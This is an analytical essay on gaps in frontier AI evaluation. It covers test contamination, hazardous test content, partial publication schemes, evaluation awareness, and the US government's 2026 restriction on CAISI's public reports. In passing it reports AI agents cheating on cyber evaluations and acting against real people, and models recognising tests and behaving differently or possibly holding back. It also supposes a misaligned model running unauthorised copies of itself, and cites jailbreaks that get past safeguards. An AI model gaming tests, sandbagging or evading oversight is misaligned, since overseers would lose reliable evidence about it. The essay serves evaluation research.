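Evaluations described models at one moment and gave little help in predicting what later models could do. For example, when FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, came out, the best models scored under 2%, and OpenAI soon reported 25% for o3. But OpenAI had run the test itself, had access to the benchmark and used far more computing power, so readers could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model.

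Open Philanthropy expected that as models became more dangerous, developers would guard them more closely and outside testers would find it harder to get enough access to examine them properly.

### What has narrowed, and what has widened

Both diagnoses group together problems that need different remedies. If no good test exists, somebody has to build one, and if a test exists but is secret, its maker has to release something. A saturated test needs a harder replacement. A result that nobody can interpret needs better reporting or a better experiment.

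The most recent official account of the problem is AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October. It warns that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) presented the guidance as a response to gaps in training and evaluation. The guidance covers both tests and the controls that developers need. AISI does not intend to make it compulsory, but hopes that the resulting practices will later inform formal standards.

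**Missing tests.** Evaluators have filled some of the gaps that Apollo Research described in *The Evals Gap*. RepliBench, SandboxEscapeBench and AISI's cyber ranges have all appeared since then, and AISI has also developed a way to measure how models assist with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. But there is now a new gap in testing during development. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months. A misaligned model could have run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or interfered with the training of its successor.

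Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where employees use the model. A public benchmark can't measure that. Apollo proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees, and has begun to move towards this arrangement itself.

Realistic tests have also become more dangerous to run. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people and organisations. In response, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet controls and began monitoring runs as they happened. It resumed most testing around the start of October. The safeguards are clearly necessary,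 but a test that cuts off a tool attackers have may understate what a model could do for them.

AISI has become more open about its test results than about its methods. In February 2024, the trade association techUK reported that AISI would keep its methods and detailed results confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* confirms that, until December 2025, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, although it had evaluated more than 30 models. AISI now publishes broad trends and many results for individual models. Readers can follow the direction of progress much better than they could two years ago, but they often can't inspect the tasks used to measure it.

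Evaluators' access to models still depends largely on companies' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety. They include the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, independent verification of companies' safety claims, and safety evidence before release. Limited access, the third weakness Open Philanthropy identified, therefore remains a problem, even though some evaluators have negotiated better access.

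**Saturated tests.** Tests have fallen further behind what models can do, and the gap will probably be hard to close. Apollo estimated that a small research team could need several months of full-time work to build one high-quality set of tests. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. By the time a test is ready, models could therefore handle tasks two or four times as long as its designers had in mind. On AISI's cyber tasks, models progressed from work suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience in 2023 to work that typically requires ten or more years of experience in 2025.

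Designers can allow for this by writing tasks well beyond the abilities of current models. Open Philanthropy asked for tasks that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or longer. Such tasks cost more to write, and almost every model will fail them at first, so a funder has to pay for a test from which it may learn very little for a while. They are also harder to check, because few people can tell whether an unsolved task is difficult or broken.

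Evaluators have better methods for making results interpretable, but also a harder job. AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and software for examining what agents did during a test. The international network of government institutes completed its guidance on automated testing in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's members include Japan, Kenya and the European Union, so its advice could make results from different countries easier to compare.

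The network's guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) is least detailed on tests of AI agents, which now matter most. It notes that many of its recommendations also apply to agents, but leaves the difficulties specific to agents to other documents. These difficulties include how reliably an agent performs, which tools and instructions it works with, and how evaluators set up the isolated environment it runs in.

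Agents' behaviour can now make scores misleading in more ways. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating inflates scores, but a model could also score too low if it recognises a test and holds back. Agents have become good at working out where they are. In April 2026 AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

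Evaluators usually cap how much computing power an agent can use on a task, which can make results confusing. AISI found that raising the cap changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks an agent can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

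## Does publishing a test spoil it or help attackers?

Test makers often withhold tasks because they worry that models will memorise the answers, attackers will learn from the questions, developers will train towards the test, or models will get better at recognising when someone is testing them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these worries than for others.

### Contamination

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, much of it copied from the web. If a test's questions and answers are on a public page, they can end up in the training data, and the model may later reproduce an answer instead of working it out. This can happen without any intention to cheat. It can even happen when the test maker has published nothing, because competitors often post their solutions to hacking exercises online.

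Suppose a model can break into 40% of the practice servers in the accountancy example without having seen the solutions, but has memorised the solutions for a fifth of all the servers. It succeeds on that fifth and on 40% of the rest, so it scores 52%. The evaluators' threshold was 50%, so they would wrongly conclude that the model had removed the amateur's obstacle.

The developer might then add protections it didn't need, which is a less serious mistake than missing a real danger. But contamination also gives developers an excuse to dismiss high scores that are genuine. A developer that has the questions could also train its model to refuse or fail them, which would lower the score without removing the capability.

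Researchers can measure the inflation by writing new questions that match the old ones in difficulty. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They wrote more than a thousand problems to resemble GSM8k, a popular public set of school arithmetic problems, and compared models' scores on the two sets. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and several families of models did consistently worse on them. The best models of the time showed little sign of inflated scores. The study suggests that contamination does raise scores, but more for some models than others. Matching difficulty would be much harder for virology questions or simulated networks than for arithmetic.

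Something similar would be possible for WMDP, the public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, removed 122 biology questions before release because they contained sensitive information. They found that two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, were about as accurate on the withheld questions as on the published ones. Both models came out before WMDP, so they couldn't have learned its questions from the release, and their results are a useful baseline. If a current model did much better on the public questions than on the 122 private ones, contamination would be a likely explanation.

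### Hazardous content

Publishing a test can reveal dangerous information. A question may alert an attacker to an obstacle they hadn't thought of, and the answer may show how to get past it. Run records can be worse than either, because a record of a successful attack on an up-to-date system contains a working attack. Even a score alone might help someone choose which model to misuse, though they could also choose by trying a few models.

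WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test dealt with this problem differently. WMDP published every question it kept, so it had to decide what was safe for anyone to read. It sorted knowledge into three levels. General biology, such as what mitochondria do, was harmless, while instructions for making smallpox were far too dangerous to include. WMDP's questions come from the level in between, which includes expert virology and methods for reconstructing viruses.

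Li and colleagues tested dangerous subjects indirectly, by writing questions about the work that comes before them, neighbouring topics, and their separate components. For example, research on making viruses more transmissible comes before the development of a new virus. At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of each question.

In a separate process to filter out sensitive content, experts flagged questions and the team immediately dropped them. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed every question in those subjects. Lawyers then helped the team check the release against American export controls. The first version had 4,157 questions and cost more than $200,000, while the later version has 3,668 questions.

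This process was careful, but the experts judged each question separately. An attacker can read the whole set, and may learn more about where the difficulties lie from over a thousand biology questions arranged by topic than from any single question. The authors reply that much of the material is already easy to find. They describe the questions on building a biological agent as consisting mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily get from routine online sources.

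The Virology Capabilities Test gets closer to what an attacker would need in practice. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, explains that the test targets knowledge researchers pick up more from lab meetings and hallway conversations than from textbooks. Its questions often include a picture. SecureBio left out a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous, and SecureBio and its partners restricted access to the remaining questions.

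| | WMDP | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Knowledge close to dangerous topics | Troubleshooting in a virology laboratory |
| What the makers left out | Every question an expert flagged as sensitive, including 122 on biology | General laboratory biology and a small amount of very hazardous virology |
| Who can read the questions | Anyone | Chosen developers, researchers and study participants |
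| What the public gets | Questions, answers, code and scores | Method, scores and sample questions |

Other people have been able to use the test even though its questions are restricted. According to an Anthropic system card quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, major developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio has also run it on models itself. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave some of its questions to human participants, who agreed not to share them outside the study.

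The public still learned something important from the scores, and policymakers could act on them without seeing the questions. The earlier comparison between OpenAI's o3 and human virologists was an average, but *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* also reports that o3 beat 94% of the experts on questions in each expert's own specialities.

But restricting access to questions makes later scores harder to interpret. SecureBio described a test of 322 questions. By November 2026, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counted 279 in the full test and excluded 172 because they needed images, which leaves 107. A reader can't compare a score on those 107 questions with o3's 44% without knowing whether they are easier than the missing ones. With WMDP, a reader could check for such a difference by running both sets of questions on the same model.

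WMDP's openness makes its questions less informative about real danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes them as textbook-like. Li and colleagues accept that WMDP, like other easy tests, is better at ruling out a danger than at establishing one, because a model that knows the facts may be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps.

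It was probably right to publish WMDP, given the kind of questions it contains, and to restrict the virology test. It's also possible to publish only part of a test. *BioDisclose* (2026) tests whether persistent users can get hazardous biomedical detail out of a model. Its makers plan to release the marking rubric, the scoring code, the overall results and descriptions of all 24 scenarios, with placeholders for the dangerous specifics. They restrict access to prompts and responses that contain those specifics. Outsiders can check the reasoning behind the scores, but they need permission to repeat the test exactly.

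### Training towards the test

Contamination raises a model's score without changing its ability. It would be more worrying if the ability rose too, which might happen if developers treated a public hacking test as a target.

Automatically scored tasks are particularly suitable for training a model to hack. A developer can let the model attempt a practice server many times, have a program check whether it found the hidden string, and adjust the model to make the successful approaches more likely. This is reinforcement learning, with the test maker supplying both the tasks and the reward. Forty servers would offer only limited practice, but software that generated thousands of them could become a useful training environment. A model would learn much less from a few hundred multiple-choice questions.

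It is hard to say how much difference a published test makes here. Companies already want models that are good at programming, and some of that skill carries over to hacking. A model may improve on a test because its developer trained it for that test, or because the developer made the model better at programming in general. To tell which, researchers could compare models' progress on a public test and a private test of the same skills. Models trained narrowly on the public tasks would improve faster on the public test. But if training on those tasks built general hacking skill, scores on both tests would rise, so researchers would also need models from developers that hadn't used the public tasks. That experiment would be hard to run, and without it the concern rests mainly on the incentives.

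Hiding a test from the public would not remove those incentives. A developer that receives a test confidentially can train on it as easily as on a public one. To prevent this, the test maker has to withhold the tasks from developers or get an enforceable promise that they won't train on them. Sharing tests only with developers protects against attackers but does little to stop the developers from training on the tests.

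Publishing a test can also encourage people to reduce the dangerous capability it measures. Li and colleagues released WMDP partly as a target for "unlearning", which means altering a trained model to remove particular knowledge. Their method reduced Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57%. The model also did much worse on the 122 private questions, so the method had removed more than the answers to the published ones.

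The altered models lost much of their ordinary knowledge of virology and computer security, and people could still teach an open-weight model the hazardous material again. But other researchers had the same questions, so they could try to do better. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* used WMDP to test a new unlearning method on two small models. With the new method, the models scored lower on the hazardous biology and cyber questions than with an established method, and their general knowledge was slightly better. WMDP is now a poor way to compare the best models, but it remains useful for unlearning research.

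### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test might hold back if the test measures dangerous skills, or behave better than usual if evaluators are examining its conduct. Either would make the result a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere.

On 2 December 2026, AISI reported that in 96% of runs of one test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The finding came with AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

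The 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was, or whether it then acted differently. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. For the model before it, the figures were 72% and 11%. An evaluator who only searched the transcripts for remarks about testing would have thought that models were recognising tests less often, when they were doing so more often.

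There is less evidence about the effect on behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take an improper shortcut, and in some runs added a line to tell them the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously, though the post calls its findings very tentative and the comparison covers a single artificial environment.

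Anthropic measures how often test awareness shapes its models' behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the company gave Mythos 5.2 a high score for this in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema criticises the company for offering little estimate of how the model's behaviour changes, or even in which direction. The direction matters a great deal for a dangerous-capability test, because the test would miss a danger if the model held back, but not if it tried harder.

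Publication could plausibly make all this worse. A model that has read the tasks might recognise one, and a model that has read many papers about testing might learn what tests tend to look like. But none of these findings comes from comparing published tests with unpublished ones. The shortcut experiment changed the model's instructions but not its training data. AISI also keeps much of its test material private, so a model can probably become suspicious without having seen the tasks, perhaps because an office network is unusually tidy or a password has been left in an obvious place.

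A developer could investigate this directly by training two copies of a small model, one on data that included published evaluations and papers about them, and one on data without them. It could then give both copies new private tasks and record how often each recognised a test and whether its score changed. Until somebody runs an experiment like this, evaluation awareness is a good reason to make tests more realistic, but a much weaker reason to keep them secret.

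### Does cryptography settle the matter?

In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) rejects the idea that publishing a test is a mistake because it shows adversaries what to evade. Taylor established the American centre that became CAISI and now runs an AI company. He writes that cryptography "settled this decades ago", since the algorithms that protect federal systems are public. NIST also used an open process to choose its newest encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and Taylor thinks this openness is why people trust them.

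The cryptographic principle is sound. An encryption algorithm is a method for scrambling a message with a secret key. Anyone can study the method, but a person without the key still can't read the message. Many experts try to break the algorithm, and their years of failed attempts are a reason to trust it. If the key leaks, its owner can easily generate another one.

An evaluation's method is like an encryption algorithm, since people can examine the threat model and scoring rule without learning the answers to any task. The tasks are more like the key, because they may lose their value once a model or its developer knows them. But tasks are more expensive to replace than keys. WMDP cost at least $48 per question, and an expert's laboratory problem or a simulated network would cost far more. Leaked tasks could also teach someone dangerous skills, such as how to grow a virus.

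The analogy therefore supports publishing methods, but not every task. Publishing methods still carries some risk, because a developer that knew exactly how much effort evaluators would put into drawing out dangerous capabilities could prepare a model to look harmless at that level of effort. Outside scrutiny is usually worth that risk, since a weak method may go uncorrected for years if nobody can examine it.

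Taylor also points to OpenAI's mathematical results, which came with proofs that anyone could download and check by computer in minutes. A correct proof stays correct even if many people have read it or the model had seen something like it before. Readers can't verify a test score in the same way, because the score depends on what the model had already seen.

Taylor's proposal is more moderate than his analogy. He wants CAISI to publish a public tier of evaluations alongside the government's classified process, which includes a secret benchmark for hacking ability. He emphasises published methods and reproducible measurements. CAISI could do all of that and still keep some tasks private.

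### Ways to publish part of a test

In a held-out test, the evaluators keep all forty practice servers private and publish the method and the results. If they reach the model through the developer's online service, the tasks pass through the developer's computers, and the developer could store them and train its next model on them. The evaluators would need either a promise that it won't or a copy of the model to run on their own machines.

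Repeated use can also make scores on private tasks less reliable. Suppose a developer submits twenty versions of a model, each of which succeeds on half of all such tasks, and announces only the best result on the forty servers. If the versions' results are independent, the best score will be about 65% on average. The evaluators can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or publishing every result.

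Evaluators can divide the servers at random, publish some and keep the rest private. Readers can then judge the quality of the published servers, and a model that does much better on those than on the private ones may have trained on them. The division has to be random because hand-picked servers may be easier or better made than the rest. The test also has to be fairly large. With ten public servers and thirty private ones, the two scores would have to differ by roughly 35 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 200 of each, a gap of about 10 points would be enough.

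**Publication after retirement.** The evaluators keep the servers private until most new models can break into them, then release everything, including the run records. Contamination no longer matters much because nobody relies on the test for new models. Outsiders can check whether the old scores were right and whether any tasks were broken, but a developer may have released a model a year before anyone discovers that its score was wrong. Retired tests can also still contain hazardous content. For example, a virology question that every model can answer may direct a person to a dangerous technique, so the evaluators would have to review each item before releasing it.

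Evaluators can generate fresh tasks for every test, using a program that builds new servers with different file names, passwords and combinations of flaws. A model can't have memorised a server that didn't exist when it was trained. It may have memorised the general pattern, though, if the program only changes superficial details, so evaluators should also vary the steps needed to succeed. They should check that the new servers are about as difficult as the old ones. They would have good reason to keep the program private, since developers could use it to train models to hack. New tasks are much easier to generate for computer networks than for laboratory problems, where an expert has to confirm that each answer is correct.

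In **outside testing on protected data**, a neutral organisation holds the tasks, runs the models and publishes the scores. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, is an example. A data owner gives NIST unpublished data and a task, and a developer submits a model. NIST runs the model on the data in a closed environment and protects both as controlled unclassified information, an official category for material that is sensitive but not secret. The developer never sees the data, and the data owner doesn't have to run the test.

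In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that lists each model, dataset and task with the score and its uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks over four phases. NIST takes models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. It warns that the early results may not carry over to other data.

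The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none of them tests dangerous capabilities. A similar programme for hacking would need simulated networks and tools for the model to use, and its staff would have to work much harder to bring out the model's full ability. It would also need models without their usual refusals, which developers may be reluctant to hand over. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expected an alarming result could decline to take part. NIST's planned security does not extend to classified material, and some biological tasks might need more protection than it provides.

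If the tasks were hidden, readers couldn't tell whether the test was any good. NIST or a similar body could let a few independent experts inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and publish their opinion. The experts could look for broken tasks and check that the hidden set matched the published description.

Better software might reduce how much the parties need to trust each other. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds open-source tools for computing on data held by different organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous measurement even when the data, the model or the benchmark must stay confidential. In a biological test, for example, the developer might never read the questions, the test maker might never get a copy of the model, and both would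 receive only the score. The agreement is to research such methods, so it doesn't yet show that they would work for a large model attempting a long task.

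## What happened when the United States restricted publication of its tests?

A held-out test keeps the tasks secret, but the public still sees the scores. In June 2026 the Trump administration withheld scores too, by telling CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. CAISI has since released three model assessments, all about Chinese models.

### CAISI's record before June 2026

CAISI can test American models before release because their developers agree to it. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI also reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed a description of these three agreements from its website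 in May 2026 without explanation, though CAISI continued testing.

The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had no provisions for informing the public about the tests, so CAISI could examine a model thoroughly and publish nothing. CAISI reportedly completed more than 40 evaluations, but it published only a handful.

Most of those evaluations concerned Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned about censorship in their answers. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November, and published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, but it trailed the best American models by about eight months, according to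 Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026).

CAISI has published much less about American models. NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes a joint pre-deployment test with AISI from before June 2025, but no model assessment on the list since then has had an American model as its subject. CAISI therefore had no ongoing series of public reports on American models for the June 2026 instruction to end.

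### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order is about defending government computer systems. Section 3, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the testing of AI models.

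Trump gave the main responsibility for section 3 to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The arrangement has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
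2. Officials use the classified benchmark to assess the model. The director of the NSA decides whether it is over the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

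The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order also rules out using section 3 to require licences for new models.

NIST has only a consulting role in this process, through the Commerce Secretary. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

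The Congressional Research Service notes that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model" and provides no new money. The scheme could miss important models if their developers decline to take part, or miss dangers if the review is too short.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA shares responsibility for setting the standard with the Treasury and CISA, but its director makes the final decision. The federation proposes using research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. They would provide a second opinion, but they depend on the government, and using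 them would not by itself make any results public.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework. An official said it had met the deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

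The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified threshold with the EU's published criteria for classifying AI systems. The EU's criteria have been vague, but outsiders can point that out because the criteria are published.

### The instruction and the reasons for it

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would continue to test models and share its findings within government. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) also attributes the news to people familiar with the matter. These accounts rest on unnamed sources, so the exact scope of the instruction is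 uncertain.

The Journal's sources said officials were increasingly concerned that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. In a more general public reply, a White House spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The concern about cyberattacks was well founded. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that, like Mythos, could build complete cyberattacks by itself. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano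 and colleagues work for a competitor of GLM's developer, but if they are roughly right, defenders had only a few months' head start, and a government would have good reason not to shorten it.

CAISI measures American models' hacking ability with some of their protections switched off, so its results show what an attacker could do after stealing a model or getting past those protections. If CAISI published detailed results, foreign intelligence services could use them to decide which model to steal, and rival developers would learn what was achievable.

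Publication could also reveal something about the classified threshold. Suppose three models score 38%, 41% and 57% on a public hacking test, and the government designates only the third as a covered frontier model. If the public and classified tests measure similar skills, the threshold probably corresponds to a public score between 41% and 57%. A developer wanting to avoid designation could then try to keep its next model's measured performance below that level.

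Confidentiality may also make developers more willing to cooperate, because participation is voluntary and a company might refuse to share an unreleased model if an embarrassing report could appear before the launch. Finally, officials had reason to prefer a temporary pause while several agencies worked out their responsibilities.

These arguments are strongest for unreleased models and for reports that explain how an attack works. They are weaker for a table of scores on a model that millions of people can already use. The order's classified benchmark covers only hacking, so it isn't a reason for CAISI to withhold a report on, say, a model's knowledge of chemistry. The concern about biological weapons might justify withholding some of that material, but it would call for reviewing each report instead of a general pause.

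### Objections from Congress

On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director. Ted Budd, a Republican, supported the NSA's role and agreed that the government had to protect critical infrastructure. He asked the administration to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible".

Budd argued that published findings help later researchers and support the many private organisations that test AI models. He also pointed out that CAISI had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models in its reports on DeepSeek. His letter made a moderate request, which the administration could have met by publishing reports with the sensitive parts removed.

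Budd reads the order as letting the director of the NSA decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Cooley thinks the same passage is about which models to designate. The wording is ambiguous because the sentence giving the director "such a determination" comes just after a clause about sharing results "as appropriate". On either reading, the order doesn't require anyone to publish an assessment.

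Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 13 August to ask for the specific reasons why CAISI could not publish its model assessments (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also objected that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan called for it to publish such findings where appropriate.

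Khanna's complaint fits the published record. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation covered censorship, but its July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 has sections only on general capabilities, hacking, the security of agents, and safeguards. Security concerns about American models seem unlikely to explain the omission of censorship.

Without a public assessment, outsiders also could not tell whether the evidence supported the government's 2026 restrictions on AI models. That year the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its results had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer.

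### What CAISI published afterwards

CAISI continued to publish some assessments. According to its own summary (CAISI, 2026), it released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, more than a month after the reported instruction. Two more assessments followed.

| Date | Model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek models | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
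| November 2025 (tested) | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model when it came out |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best American models |
| *June 2026* | *Reported instruction to stop publishing* | |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Well below the best American models at hacking |
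| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

The number of assessments did not fall after the instruction. CAISI published three in the nine months or so before it and three in the three and a half months after it. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That overstates the change, since the GLM-5.3 assessment was less than two months old. But NIST's list shows no further model assessments up to early December, only guidance on methods and on responding to incidents, and there was no public sign by then that the administration had lifted the instruction.

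Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, or the instruction may have covered only tests done under agreements with developers. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own cloud servers, so it had no developer's secrets to protect.

CAISI's full report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), shows what a government can add. Z.ai claimed that the model ranked between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI wrote. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on the public test SWE-bench Verified and by 19 on PortBench. Contamination of the public test could explain why the gap was smaller there, though the two tests also measure different skills. Z.ai had published no results for hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, and CAISI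 tested all three.

An appendix to the report also lists the hacking scores of named American models, tested with some of their protections off, even though the instruction might have been expected to prevent publication of such scores.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
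| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each. CTF-Archive is a set of capture-the-flag exercises. Both tests are public. Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at building browser attacks but not at capture-the-flag exercises, a difference that a single ranking would not show. If officials approved this appendix, they presumably thought such scores were safe enough to publish.

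Scores in an appendix are still a poor substitute for a report on an American model. CAISI chose the tests to assess GLM-5.2 and included the American models for comparison. Its report measures whether models answer sensitive biological questions, and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. It therefore doesn't show how much Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 could help someone make a biological weapon.

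Readers may also have trouble reconciling CAISI's reports with each other. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in the earlier report. The difference is small, but a reader would probably need the run records to explain it. The text of the joint assessment also refers to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them.

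Some of CAISI's work has reached the public through a company. On 28 October Scale AI, which builds tests for businesses and governments, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 leading models and published the findings. The questions themselves are kept private. On average, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. They often identified a possible harmful use of a question but answered it anyway.

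DualChem helps fill the gap in public chemistry testing. It also shows that CAISI can contribute to public evaluations without publishing a report of its own. Scale wants to build more tests for the government, though, so it has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing officials. Scale's researchers wanted to know how much a novice gains from using a model, but accuracy on a set of questions is only indirect evidence of that.

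### A public tier beside the classified one

Taylor proposes a public tier and wants CAISI to begin it with biodefence, child safety and ways of tracing AI-generated material, because NIST already has expert groups working on them. The published results would show what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. Taylor also suggests that government buyers could ask for this evidence.

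Engineers inside the AI companies would build the evaluations. Taylor compares this to chip manufacturing, where measuring a wafer after each step shows which step went wrong, while testing the finished wafer shows only that it failed. He says the centre's original design was wrong on this point, because its small team had neither the money nor the access to work alongside developers.

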